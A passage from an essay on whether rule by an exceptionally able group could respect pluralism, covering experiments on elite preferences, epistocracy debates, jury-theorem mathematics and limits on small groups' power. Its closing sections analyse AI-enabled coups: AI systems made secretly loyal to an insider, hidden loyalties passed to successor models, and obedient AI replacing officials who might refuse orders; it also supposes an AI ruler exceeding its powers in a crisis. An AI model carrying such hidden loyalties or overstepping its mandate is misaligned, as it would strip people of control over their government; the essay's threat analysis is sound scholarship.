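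When a coin toss decided the winner, the students left the winner with about $4.30 and the loser with $1.70, on average. Pooled results from four samples of the American public correspond to about $3.90 and $2.10. Two of those samples did not differ significantly from the students, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The students also reacted much more strongly than the public when moving money meant losing half of it. The same pattern appeared among undergraduate business students at Cornell.

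Preuss and colleagues therefore provide fairly good evidence that some future elites tolerate more inequality and dislike waste more. They don't provide evidence of selfishness, because the students gained nothing from their choices. They also don't show that intelligence caused these preferences. People who care about efficiency may choose to study business, or business schools may teach students to care about it.

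Teaching seems to have some influence on how people treat others in experiments. Yale Law School randomly assigns new students to their first-term teachers, and *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2009) used this to compare students who were otherwise alike. Students whose teachers emphasised traditional economics put more weight on efficiency than those whose teachers drew on the humanities. If one term of classes can change these choices, it is risky to attribute differences between elites and other people to ability.

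The difference could still affect how a capable group governed. Rulers who care more about the total benefit than its distribution might close a town's only factory because the money would do more good elsewhere. They would be neglecting the townspeople's interests, though not out of greed.

### Leaders with more power

People who hold power usually sought it, so selfish behavior among managers could mean that power changes people or that selfish people become managers. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis separated these explanations in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015) by assigning power to participants. They had some participants lead groups and decide how much everyone in their group would be paid. A leader could raise the group's total earnings, or take more money personally and reduce the total. Some leaders had more followers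 than others, and some had more payment options to choose from.

In an experiment with 478 people, leaders made more of these harmful choices when they had more followers or more discretion. The researchers then followed 240 people over a series of decisions. Participants who had scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The most corrupt leaders had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

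The random assignment makes this better evidence about power than any comparison between real managers and their staff. However, part of the effect may be due to opportunity. Leaders with more discretion can make harmful choices that others can't, so they may behave worse without having become worse people. This distinction hardly matters for the parity argument, since people suffer just as much whether power made a leader willing to exploit them or gave an already willing leader the chance.

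The testosterone result deserves more caution because it depends on a combination of two factors in the smaller experiment, and a sample of 240 is not large for detecting such a combination. The second experiment supports the general finding about power, but the same team ran both experiments.

### Social class

Social class, which researchers measure by income, education, occupation or people's own sense of their rank, is a rough indicator of elite membership. Paul Piff and his colleagues reported in *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (2012) that upper-class people behaved less ethically in seven studies. Observers at a crossroads near San Francisco found that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers. In another study, students compared themselves with either the poorest or the richest people in the country, then could take sweets from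 a jar that the researchers said was for children in a nearby laboratory. Students who felt rich after comparing themselves with the poorest took about twice as many sweets as the others.

The results became famous, but there are several reasons to doubt them. The studies were fairly small, and the psychologist Gregory Francis pointed out that it was unlikely that all seven would succeed with samples that size, even if the effect was real. This suggests that the published results made the evidence look stronger than it was. Drivers of expensive cars may also not be typical of upper-class people. Piff's team had earlier found that lower-class people were more generous to strangers, but two preregistered replications in 2020 did not find that effect.

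Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle tested the idea on a much larger scale in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (2015). They analysed eight data sets from representative samples in several countries, some with more than 30,000 people. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their income, volunteered more and were more helpful. In a game with 1,421 players, they were also more likely to trust a stranger with money and to return a fair share when a stranger trusted them. None of the analyses showed the effect that Piff's team had reported.

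Most of these data are self-reported, and people may exaggerate their good deeds. Rich people can also give more without missing it, and some of their donations go to institutions they use, such as universities and opera houses. The game avoids both problems, though it measures trust as well as kindness.

*High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous* (Côté, House and Willer, 2015) suggested a way to reconcile the two sets of results. If people with high incomes become less generous only where inequality is high, studies in different places could reach different conclusions. But a 2024 attempt to replicate the paper's online experiment failed.

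The studies with larger samples are more convincing, so there is little reason to believe that upper-class people are generally less kind. But neither side's studies tested how upper-class people treat those they have power over, and someone who donates generously to a food bank may still evict tenants whenever it is profitable.

### Larger stakes and greater ability

Premise 3 of the parity argument is that a very capable group might disregard other people's interests. These experiments give little support to the idea that intelligence itself makes people either selfish or kind. People who score high on intelligence tests cooperate when it benefits them. The evidence that power leads people to exploit others is stronger, which suggests that the danger from a capable group would depend more on the position it held than on its intelligence.

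Even ordinary selfishness could matter in a small group. Fisman and colleagues classified 16% of their 1,002 Americans as selfish and 31% as impartial, with most people in between. Age, income, education and other background characteristics together explained only about 5% of the variation. A group of five people drawn at random from this population would have a 58% chance of including at least one selfish person, but only a 3% chance of having a selfish majority. If the way people reached the group doubled the selfish share to 32%, the chance of a selfish majority would rise to 19%. However, being selfish with a few dollars is very different from being willing to oppress people.

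It is hard to know how people's choices would change if more were at stake. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found that large payments did not significantly change people's views about what is fair. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 people to divide real or imaginary money with someone else. More people chose an equal split when the money was imaginary, and choices varied more when it was real. Choices also varied more when the researchers raised the amount from £1 to £5. People's statements about how they would share are therefore an imperfect guide to what they do, even when the sums are small.

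People may behave differently when the stakes are control of a country rather than these sums. Someone who shares £5 out of habit might not share if it meant giving up an army, while people who would happily keep a stranger's £5 might be horrified at the thought of ruining the stranger's life. Participants also know that researchers are watching, that the game will soon end and that nobody will be seriously hurt.

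The experiments provide even less evidence about people far outside the normal range of ability. A random sample of 1,002 Americans would probably include only one or two people more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and almost certainly nobody more than 5 above. Even the low scorers in the cooperation experiments were university students, so they were probably more intelligent than most people.

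Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma was worthwhile for a selfish player because a cheated partner could retaliate. Against someone who could only go on cooperating, defecting would earn 50 points instead of 48 in every round. A rational selfish player, however intelligent, would therefore cooperate with equals and defect against anyone who couldn't fight back. So the high scorers' good record with partners who could retaliate doesn't show how they would treat people who couldn't.

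## Whether government by the ablest can respect pluralism

A small, very capable group that took power and sincerely cared about everyone's welfare might let people worship, marry and trade as they liked. Pluralism requires more than this tolerance, because other groups must also hold power of their own. If the rulers could end everyone's freedoms at any time, people would have those freedoms only because the rulers allowed them. Defenders of rule by the ablest therefore have to show either that it would leave other people some real power or that good government is worth more than pluralism.

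### Plato, Mill and Brennan

Plato thought good government mattered more than rule by the people. In the *Republic* he compares a democratic city to a ship. Its owner, who represents the people, is strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation, and they call the one person who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to govern after decades of study and testing. He would have denied them private property and families so that they had little reason to rule for their own benefit.

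Plato's city has hardly any room for disagreement. The rulers censor poetry and teach a myth that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule. Plato's comparison of the city to a ship is also misleading, because passengers usually agree on where they want to go. A navigator can find the safest route to a port but has no special knowledge of which port the passengers should prefer.

John Stuart Mill made a much milder proposal in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought nearly all adults should vote, including women, but he would have excluded anyone who could not read, write or do simple arithmetic, and anyone receiving poor relief. He also thought educated people should have more than one vote. He would have judged education by occupation, university degrees or an examination open to poor people too. In a pamphlet two years earlier, he suggested one vote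 for an unskilled labourer and five or six for a lawyer or doctor.

Mill added, importantly for pluralism, that educated people must never have enough extra votes to outvote the rest of the community, because they would then pass laws in the interest of their own class.

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, which distributes political power according to knowledge or competence. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he divides citizens into "hobbits", who ignore politics, "hooligans", who follow it like sports fans, and "vulcans", who reason about it calmly. He thinks most people are close to one of the first two types. One vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves.

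Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted someone, they would wrong the defendant, even if the court had chosen them fairly. Voters also impose their decisions on other people, so Brennan argues that those people have a right to competent voters. He considers remedies including a test for the right to vote, extra votes for knowledgeable people, and a council of experts that could veto laws but not make them.

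Any such test gives power to whoever writes it. American states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, until Congress began banning the tests in 1965. Brennan replies that we should compare a flawed epistocracy with flawed democracies rather than ideal ones. That comparison is fair, but voters can remove a bad government more easily than people barred from voting can repeal a bad test.

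### Aristotle's dilemma

Aristotle was more sympathetic to ordinary citizens. In the *Politics* he suggests that together they may judge better than a few excellent people, just as a feast many people contribute to can be better than a dinner one person provides. He also denies that only experts can judge expert work, since the person who lives in a house may judge it better than the builder. He would let ordinary citizens elect officials and call them to account, but not hold the highest offices individually.

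Aristotle considers a person, or a group too small to form a city, whose virtue and political ability exceed those of everyone else put together. He says such a person would be like "a God among men" and that treating them as an equal would be unjust. He mentions a fable in which hares demand equality and the lions ask where the hares' claws and teeth are.

A city could expel exceptionally capable people. Under ostracism, Athenian voters could exile someone for ten years without accusing them of any crime. Aristotle saw some justice in this, comparing it to a chorus master who won't let one singer drown out the rest, however well that person sings. But he thought cities had mostly used ostracism to settle factional disputes, and that it would be wrong to expel someone for outstanding virtue. Nor did he think ordinary people could rule over such a person, which he compared to claiming to rule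 over Zeus. The only alternative he saw was for everyone to obey willingly and make the person king for life.

Aristotle's superior person is better than everyone else in virtue as well as ability, and everybody can see it. Enhanced people might be much more intelligent without being any kinder, and test scores couldn't confirm their virtue. Aristotle also requires the superior person to surpass all other citizens combined. No living person comes close to that, and a few dozen enhanced people probably wouldn't either.

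Elsewhere in the same book, Aristotle reports an argument that the law should rule, with the best people serving as its guardians, because passion can distort the judgement of even the best rulers. Under this arrangement, a city could use exceptional people's ability without exiling them or making them kings.

### Knowledge and the right to rule

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a superior few "guardianship" and argued against it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would need moral judgement, technical knowledge and enough virtue to use both for the public good, and Dahl thought no identifiable group had ever shown it had all three. Technical knowledge doesn't settle most political questions. For example, a physicist can estimate the damage from a nuclear explosion but has no special insight into how much risk of war a country should accept to deter an enemy.

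Part of Dahl's case against guardianship depends on the limits of actual people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligent system might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. Enhanced people might come closer to it than anyone does now. Dahl could still doubt their virtue, but opponents of guardianship would then need a reason to object to guardians who were both wise and good.

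In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others. He denies that this knowledge gives them any authority, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

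Estlund also considers religion. If one religion is true, its followers know something very important that others don't. If knowledge gave people a right to rule, these believers could rule everyone who honestly doubted their faith. Estlund concludes that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Qualified views include many mistaken ones, but exclude views such as the belief that one race should rule the others. Reasonable people can doubt any claim that a group is wiser than the rest, so no group can base its rule on that claim.

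In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund explains that someone might reasonably doubt the judgement of educated people because they may share a trait that distorts their moral views. Researchers can correct for known sources of bias, such as race, class, gender and religion, but there may be others nobody has thought of. This doubt would be especially reasonable about people whose parents had all used the same genetic predictor.

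Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. Tossing a coin would be fair, but hardly anyone would accept it as a way to make laws. He compares democracy to a jury trial. In his view, a jury's verdict should bind people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to find the truth and people with very different views can recognise this. A democracy must do better than chance, but it need not do better than every possible group of experts.

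*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) reports doubts about whether there is any principled way to decide which points of view the acceptability test should count as qualified. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) argues that the test does not rule out the kind of plural voting Mill proposed. In a more direct reply, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that competence gives anyone a right to rule.

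Brennan's reply is weaker than it seems. If a state takes the vote away from half its citizens, the other half rules them. The excluded citizens can then ask, as Estlund does, why they should trust the test that separated the two groups.

Viehoff rejects epistocracy without using the acceptability test. Viehoff argues that obeying an expert makes sense when it makes up for a person's own unreliability, which it can't do if the person is as likely to choose the wrong expert as to reach the wrong answer alone. Someone who can't judge a tax policy may be equally unable to judge which of two economists is right about it. In a divided society, citizens would have reason to follow different experts, so no single expert would have authority over everyone.

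Viehoff's objection would weaken if the gap in ability became very large, because a group with a long and obvious record of success would be easier to identify. Estlund's might weaken too, because it would eventually be unreasonable to deny that the group knew more. But the group would probably establish its record in fields such as engineering and medicine, where people agree on what counts as success, and a record of curing diseases is poor evidence that someone knows how to divide land between two religious communities.

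Neither Estlund nor Viehoff wants to keep able people out of office. Viehoff explicitly allows voters to consider expertise when they choose representatives. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and argue that a well-functioning representative democracy is already a defensible form of epistocracy. The Swedish military test scores fit this description, since members of parliament had scored well above the average man. But voters gave those politicians their power and could take it away, which differs greatly from rule by people who chose themselves.

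### The kind master

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom applies even if everyone agrees that the rulers are wise and kind. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he still depends on the master's mood and has to stay on good terms with him. According to Pettit, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. A benevolent group that nobody could remove would therefore reduce everyone else's freedom as soon as it took power.

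Critics think this standard is impossible to meet. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always overpower any one person if they chose to act together. If an unused capacity is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated by their neighbours. Defenders of Pettit can reply that neighbours would first have to organise and persuade each other, whereas an unchecked ruler only has to give an order. That difference is real, but the reply depends on treating domination as a matter of degree.

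Insisting on non-domination may also require people to give up too much. If a benevolent group could halve the number of children who die each year, many parents would gladly accept less control over the government. Pettit's theory explains what they would lose but doesn't show that they would be wrong to accept. A voter might reasonably accept this arrangement for five years but not permanently, because benevolent rulers can change and their successors may be less kind.

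### Forty-one voters and one expert

Defenders of democracy can also challenge the assumption that the ablest would make better decisions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analysed votes between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains his result that if voters' errors are independent and each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, a larger group is more likely to decide correctly, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows.

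A majority of 41 voters who are each right 60% of the time is about as reliable as one expert who is right 90% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 4,100 to match the expert. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that a majority of 100,000 such voters would be wrong only about once in eight billion decisions.

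They treat this absurdly good result as evidence that something is wrong with the assumptions. The theorem also implies that when voters are more often wrong than right, a majority is even more likely to be wrong than a single voter. If each of the 41 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right less than 10% of the time.

Independence is an even less realistic assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and keeps them from talking to each other. The economists may still all make the same mistake because they have read the same misleading accounts from banks and learned the same theories, so asking more economists would hardly help.

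Statisticians have a simple formula for this problem, which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply to teams of AI systems. If *N* voters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

*N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, the 41 voters are worth about eight, and their majority is right only about 72% of the time. However many voters there are, they are never worth more than ten.

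The table compares several kinds of shared error. In the third row, the public evidence is misleading one time in five. Voters are right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% when it is misleading, so they are still right 60% of the time on average. In the last two rows, a third of voters copy a leader, while the rest judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time.

| How voters decide | Majority of 41 is right | Majority of a million is right |
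|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | Almost always |
| With errors correlated at 0.1 | 72% | 74% |
| From evidence that misleads one time in five | 80% | 80% |
| A third copy a leader who is right 60% of the time | 64% | 60% |
| A third copy an expert who is right 90% of the time | 91% | 90% |

Shared evidence sets a limit that adding voters cannot overcome, and so does a shared leader once enough people follow them. In a very large electorate like this one, a leader whom more than a sixth of voters copy decides every vote. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this kind of influence into a correlation between votes, so researchers can compare the two approaches.

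These results support the epistocrat, because an expert who is right 90% of the time would do much better than a million voters with shared errors. But the last row shows that a country can benefit from an expert without taking away anyone's vote. If a third of voters trust the expert, the majority becomes almost exactly as accurate as the expert. The other voters can't correct the expert's mistakes while so many people follow the expert, but those followers can stop after a disaster.

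Correlated errors affect experts as well. If five independent experts are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote would be right 99% of the time, and it would take about 140 independent ordinary voters to match them. The experts would lose much of this advantage if they thought alike, as Benson-Tilsen fears a cohort of enhanced people might.

The mathematics gives some support to Mill's plural voting. If votes are independent and everyone knows how reliable each voter is, the most accurate rule gives a voter who is right with probability *p* a weight proportional to

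*ln(p / (1 − p))*

By this formula, the expert should have 5.4 times as many votes as an ordinary voter, which is close to what Mill suggested for lawyers and doctors. An expert with five votes and 40 ordinary voters with one each would together be right about 95% of the time, more often than either the expert or the voters alone.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for large groups. If we know nothing about how competent voters are, Condorcet's result is very unlikely to hold. It becomes very likely if competent voters get extra weight, even when everyone keeps at least one vote. But the weights have to match competence reasonably well, so someone must first measure political competence in a way that other people accept.

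Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a dam will hold. The question of whether to flood a valley that one community considers sacred may have no correct answer, or the answer may depend on how much the loss matters to that community. Outsiders could be far more intelligent than the community's members and still be worse at judging how much it matters.

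### Whether diversity beats ability

Another argument for including many people is that they may find better solutions. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, found that a team of randomly chosen problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individuals. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) write in *Diversity and Democracy* that people have usually taken this result to favour democracy over epistocracy.

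The problem-solvers were simple computer procedures that searched for the highest value in a circle of 2,000 random values. Each procedure had an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. One with the list 12, 4, 13 checked the value 12 places ahead and moved there if it was higher. It then tried 4 places, then 13, then 12 again, and stopped when none of its steps led to a higher value. Its ability was the average value it reached from all possible starting points.

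From 6,840 possible searchers, Hong and Page compared teams of the ten best with teams of ten chosen at random, and the random teams usually did better. Their explanation was that the best searchers tend to resemble each other, so they get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* lists the members of one team of each kind. The ten best searchers used only 10 different step lengths between them, while the ten random searchers used 19. The random team therefore had more ways to escape from a position where one member was stuck.

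Thompson nevertheless disputes that diversity explains the result. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two searchers by counting the places where their lists differed. When Thompson built teams that were as diverse as possible by this measure, they did worse than typical random teams. Thompson concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

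However, that measure treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both searchers can take the same steps. A team can therefore get the highest diversity score while using few different step lengths. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer defends the original interpretation and argues that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity.

Thompson's criticism of the accompanying theorem is more damaging. Hong and Page assume that even the best searcher sometimes gets stuck, and that some other searcher can always improve on any position except the best one. Thompson explains the proof with six searchers and a die. If you roll the die 50 times and take the searcher that matches each number, you will almost certainly get all six, and together they always find the best position. If you roll it 10,000 times and keep the best 50 results, you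 will almost certainly get 50 copies of the same searcher, which do worse than the six because they all get stuck in the same places.

This shows only that one searcher with useful colleagues does better than the same searcher with copies of itself. An employer can learn very little from it, because the best applicants for a job are not copies of each other. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses the theorem to argue for democracy.

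Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that the point about randomness is valuable. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicate the models and conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models do not reliably show when. This seems right. The simulation illustrates a plausible danger of recruiting people who all think alike, but it can't show that a random group of citizens would govern better than a varied group of very able people.

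*Great minds think different* applies the same concern to gene editing, where parents' choices could make people think more alike. A programme could reduce this danger by using many different predictors. However, as Thompson points out, a searcher that checked all 2,000 positions would always find the best one and would need no colleagues. The argument from diversity therefore weakens as one agent becomes more capable, and it would offer little protection from an agent that could do everything the rest of us can.

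### Rost's six tests

Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and citizens. Theorists who ask rulers to give reasons that citizens can accept assume that citizens can follow those reasons. Pettit's demand that citizens control the government likewise assumes that they can tell when it has wronged them. Nobody had to state the assumption before because it has always been true.

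To examine what happens without it, Rost asks six questions about any proposed ruler. For each question, the table gives Rost's example of an existing institution and the result for a superintelligent AI system that has limited legal powers and at least tries to do its job.

| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Superintelligent ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for decisions? | Wisconsin judges may consult a secret risk score but not base a sentence on it alone | Fails, and needs new theory |
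| Accountability | Can anyone demand answers and impose penalties? | Legislators question central bankers and influence who replaces them | In doubt, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct or remove the ruler? | Roman dictators had a six-month limit | In doubt, but better technology might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest decisions? | Courts and member states check the European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
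| Subsidiarity | Does the ruler leave to lower levels what they can do themselves? | National parliaments can object to proposed European laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the system survive the ruler's failure? | Regulators added safeguards after the 2008 financial crisis | Fails, but better design might help |

The failure of legitimacy depends on the difference between reasoning that is kept secret and reasoning that people cannot understand. The company that made the Wisconsin risk score kept its method secret, but people could have understood the method if the company had published it. A superintelligent system might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. Limiting it to reasoning that people can understand could remove the advantage that made them want its help.

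Subsidiarity fails more gradually. If the system managed one problem well, legislators would have good reason to give it another. A crisis might lead it to exceed its powers, and people grateful for the result would probably approve afterwards. Each step could be democratic, but elected bodies would eventually have little left to decide.

Rost also expects several safeguards to fail together. A secretive central bank may still have to answer questions in parliament, and a government can refuse to reappoint a governor whose answers are poor. These checks are fairly independent as long as the overseers can judge the bank's work. If they can't, they don't know which questions to ask, whether the answers are honest or when to replace a governor.

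Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so one might object that a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, so the tests do distinguish between better and worse arrangements. This answers only part of the objection, because Rost treats failure on any one test as enough to reject a proposal but admits that existing institutions don't fully pass all six. A supporter of AI government could say that the new ruler should only have to do better than those institutions, not meet a standard that no government has met.

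### Where experts, enhanced humans and AI would fall

Rost discusses AI and does not apply the tests to enhanced humans. Applying them is difficult because Rost describes comparability in two ways, as the similarity of minds and as overseers' ability to judge what the ruler does. Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge this, but doesn't claim that it happens at a sharp threshold.

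Existing experts fall on the safe side of the line under both descriptions. A central banker has an ordinary human mind, and legislators can hire economists to explain what the bank is doing. Voters can also see whether prices are rising, even if they would not know how to set interest rates.

Enhanced humans would have the same basic kind of mind as everyone else, so by the first description they would remain comparable. Under the second, the answer depends on the size of the enhancement and how many people received it. Half a standard deviation, roughly what embryo selection might add, would make no difference to oversight. If a few people were 5 standard deviations above the mean, most voters could not follow their hardest arguments. But thousands of people just below them could follow those arguments and explain the main points to others, much as staff economists do for legislators.

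This chain of explanation would fail if everyone who understood the group's reasoning either belonged to the group or depended on it. The gap between the group and everyone else could then be radical in practice, even if no human were incomprehensible in principle. This is more likely if one government or company controls enhancement than if many countries and families use it.

Enhanced people would also meet some of the other tests more easily. Rost notes that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the ruler is not a person, but voters or colleagues could dismiss an enhanced official, who would in any case grow old and die. A group whose members sometimes disagreed would also be more resilient than the single AI system Rost analyses.

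A superintelligent AI system would be past the line by either description, because Rost defines superintelligence that way. Less capable AI systems could be on either side. People can often check an answer they could not have found, so an AI adviser may be far better than its overseers at finding solutions and still remain under their control. But a system that made millions of decisions a day could overwhelm its overseers even if a person could understand each decision.

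### The gap and the power

Pettit would object to a general of average intelligence whom nobody can remove, but not to a committee of brilliant advisers whom parliament can dismiss at any time. Estlund would ask both what gave them the right to rule, and the advisers could answer that they don't rule anyone. When the ablest are people alive today, the objection to their rule is therefore almost entirely to unchecked power, and it would be equally strong if the rulers were rich, holy or chosen by lot.

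A larger gap in ability makes the argument from results more attractive. Dahl's doubts about the guardians' knowledge, Viehoff's problem of identifying experts and the arguments from diversity would lose some force if one group really did make much better decisions. But the gap would also make the group's power harder to check, because a group that nobody else could understand might obey every law and still do as it liked. The size of the gap therefore matters mainly as one way power can become unchecked.

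Mill's condition on plural voting suggests that enhanced people could advise governments, run for election and hold many important offices, as long as they could not together outvote or overrule everyone else. The condition would permit a parliament in which a fifth of the members were enhanced, but not a council of enhanced people whose decisions nobody else could reverse, even if all its members were kind.

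## What limits a small group's power, and what control of AI changes

The fourth premise of the parity argument is that nobody could correct a very capable group once it had taken control. So far, human rulers have always faced limits. They need other people to carry out their orders, they have rivals, their supporters quarrel, laws restrain them to some degree, and they eventually die.

### The people who carry out the orders

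David Hume observed in 1741 that the ruled always far outnumber their rulers, so even a tyrant depends on opinion. An emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his own guards.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the German government. The army refused to fire on the rebels, and the elected ministers fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and about 12 million workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. The plotters who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the secret police. They also failed, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

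Suppose a takeover needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the plotters needed only five officials, it would be about 59%.

Officials' decisions depend on what they expect others to do. Naunihal Singh, who studied Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they want to avoid a civil war. Plotters who make their success look certain can therefore win over an army that doesn't support them. Stalin's officials carried out orders that many of them dreaded, because anyone who refused alone risked being shot. A small group's need for cooperation protects people only when those who want to refuse can count on others to refuse too.

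Exceptional ability might help someone persuade officials or choose the right moment to act, but a group of 500 enhanced people would still depend on soldiers, electricians and tax collectors. Only a population of millions could staff a government and an army by itself. A group's need for outside help therefore depends more on its size than on its members' intelligence.

### Rivals, quarrels, laws and death

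James Madison, who helped design the US Constitution, wanted ambitious people in different branches of government to restrain one another. Highly capable people today have plenty of rivals, since thousands of others are almost as intelligent. But rivals protect everyone else only while they compete. Around 60 BC, Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus secretly agreed to support one another, and for several years they got much of what they wanted despite a constitution meant to keep any one man from dominating Rome. Enhanced people might have no rivals outside their own group at first, especially if one government controlled the technology.

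The Roman alliance eventually collapsed into civil war, and ruling groups often break up from within. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. Fear of betrayal can make a ruler cautious, but a coup often just replaces one dictator with another. Quarrels help outsiders more when each faction needs their support. In 1867, for example, Britain's Conservatives roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outdo the Liberals.

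Enhanced people might quarrel less. The high scorers in the Warwick experiments kept cooperating when it benefited them in the long run, and Benson-Tilsen worries that an early cohort could think alike. If so, disagreement would restrain such a group less than it has restrained other elites.

Laws and elections depend on people's willingness to enforce them. A court has no army, and a defeated president leaves because officials and soldiers start obeying the winner. In established democracies this works well against able people, and it would work equally well against a few enhanced ones. Someone very clever is more likely to change the rules, as Robert Moses did, than to break them. Changing them doesn't require genius if nobody is in a position to object. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2.

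Death is the most reliable limit on one person's power but a weak limit on a group's. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases since 1946 in which a dictator died in office. A surviving regime's policies can still change a great deal. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners. Enhanced people would also die, though they might find ways to live longer. They could recruit successors but could not guarantee that those successors would share their goals.

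### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could have AI systems built to obey them personally. Someone inside an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to that person, so that the systems advanced that person's interests while seeming to serve their users. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion or weapons development. A head of government is probably best placed to demand personal obedience, while the executives of a leading AI company are probably best placed to arrange the other two.

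All three make human cooperation less necessary. If obedient machines replaced 45 of the 50 officials in the earlier example, the chance that nobody would refuse would rise from 0.5% to 59%. The machines would not have to replace a whole army, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. It adds that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that armed forces will hopefully be careful about which systems they use. But competition with another country could make them hurry, and even rigorous tests might miss secret loyalties. AI systems also help build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could spread from one generation to the next.

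People could lose influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought, voting and consumer choice could become weaker ways to control governments and the economy. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours, is that even a selfish government now wants healthy and educated citizens because they work and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of its revenue, it would lose that incentive. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, and many of them are dictatorships. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive the loss of this incentive.

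The people controlling an AI system would not have to be exceptionally intelligent. Robert Moses needed rare skill to find powers that legislators had overlooked, but an official of average ability could ask an AI system to find such powers. The official would need a position that gave access to the system, a willingness to misuse it, and opponents who lacked an equally capable one. The capability gap in the parity argument would then be between the two sides' AI systems.

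The arrangement is seriously risky for the plotters, because dismissing everyone who might refuse an order would also remove everyone who could stop the AI. They would have to trust it completely. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of misaligned AI might deter some people from trying. It might not deter someone who was overconfident or expected a rival to try first.

### What else AI could weaken

A company or country whose AI improved itself might leave its rivals far behind. If it began with 1% of the world's output and doubled its own output every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 14 years. 80,000 Hours calls such scenarios speculative, and this one requires a monopoly to last for more than a decade while others try to copy, tax or attack whoever holds it. If the monopoly did last, a regime that held it could end up with no foreign enemies able to threaten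 it.

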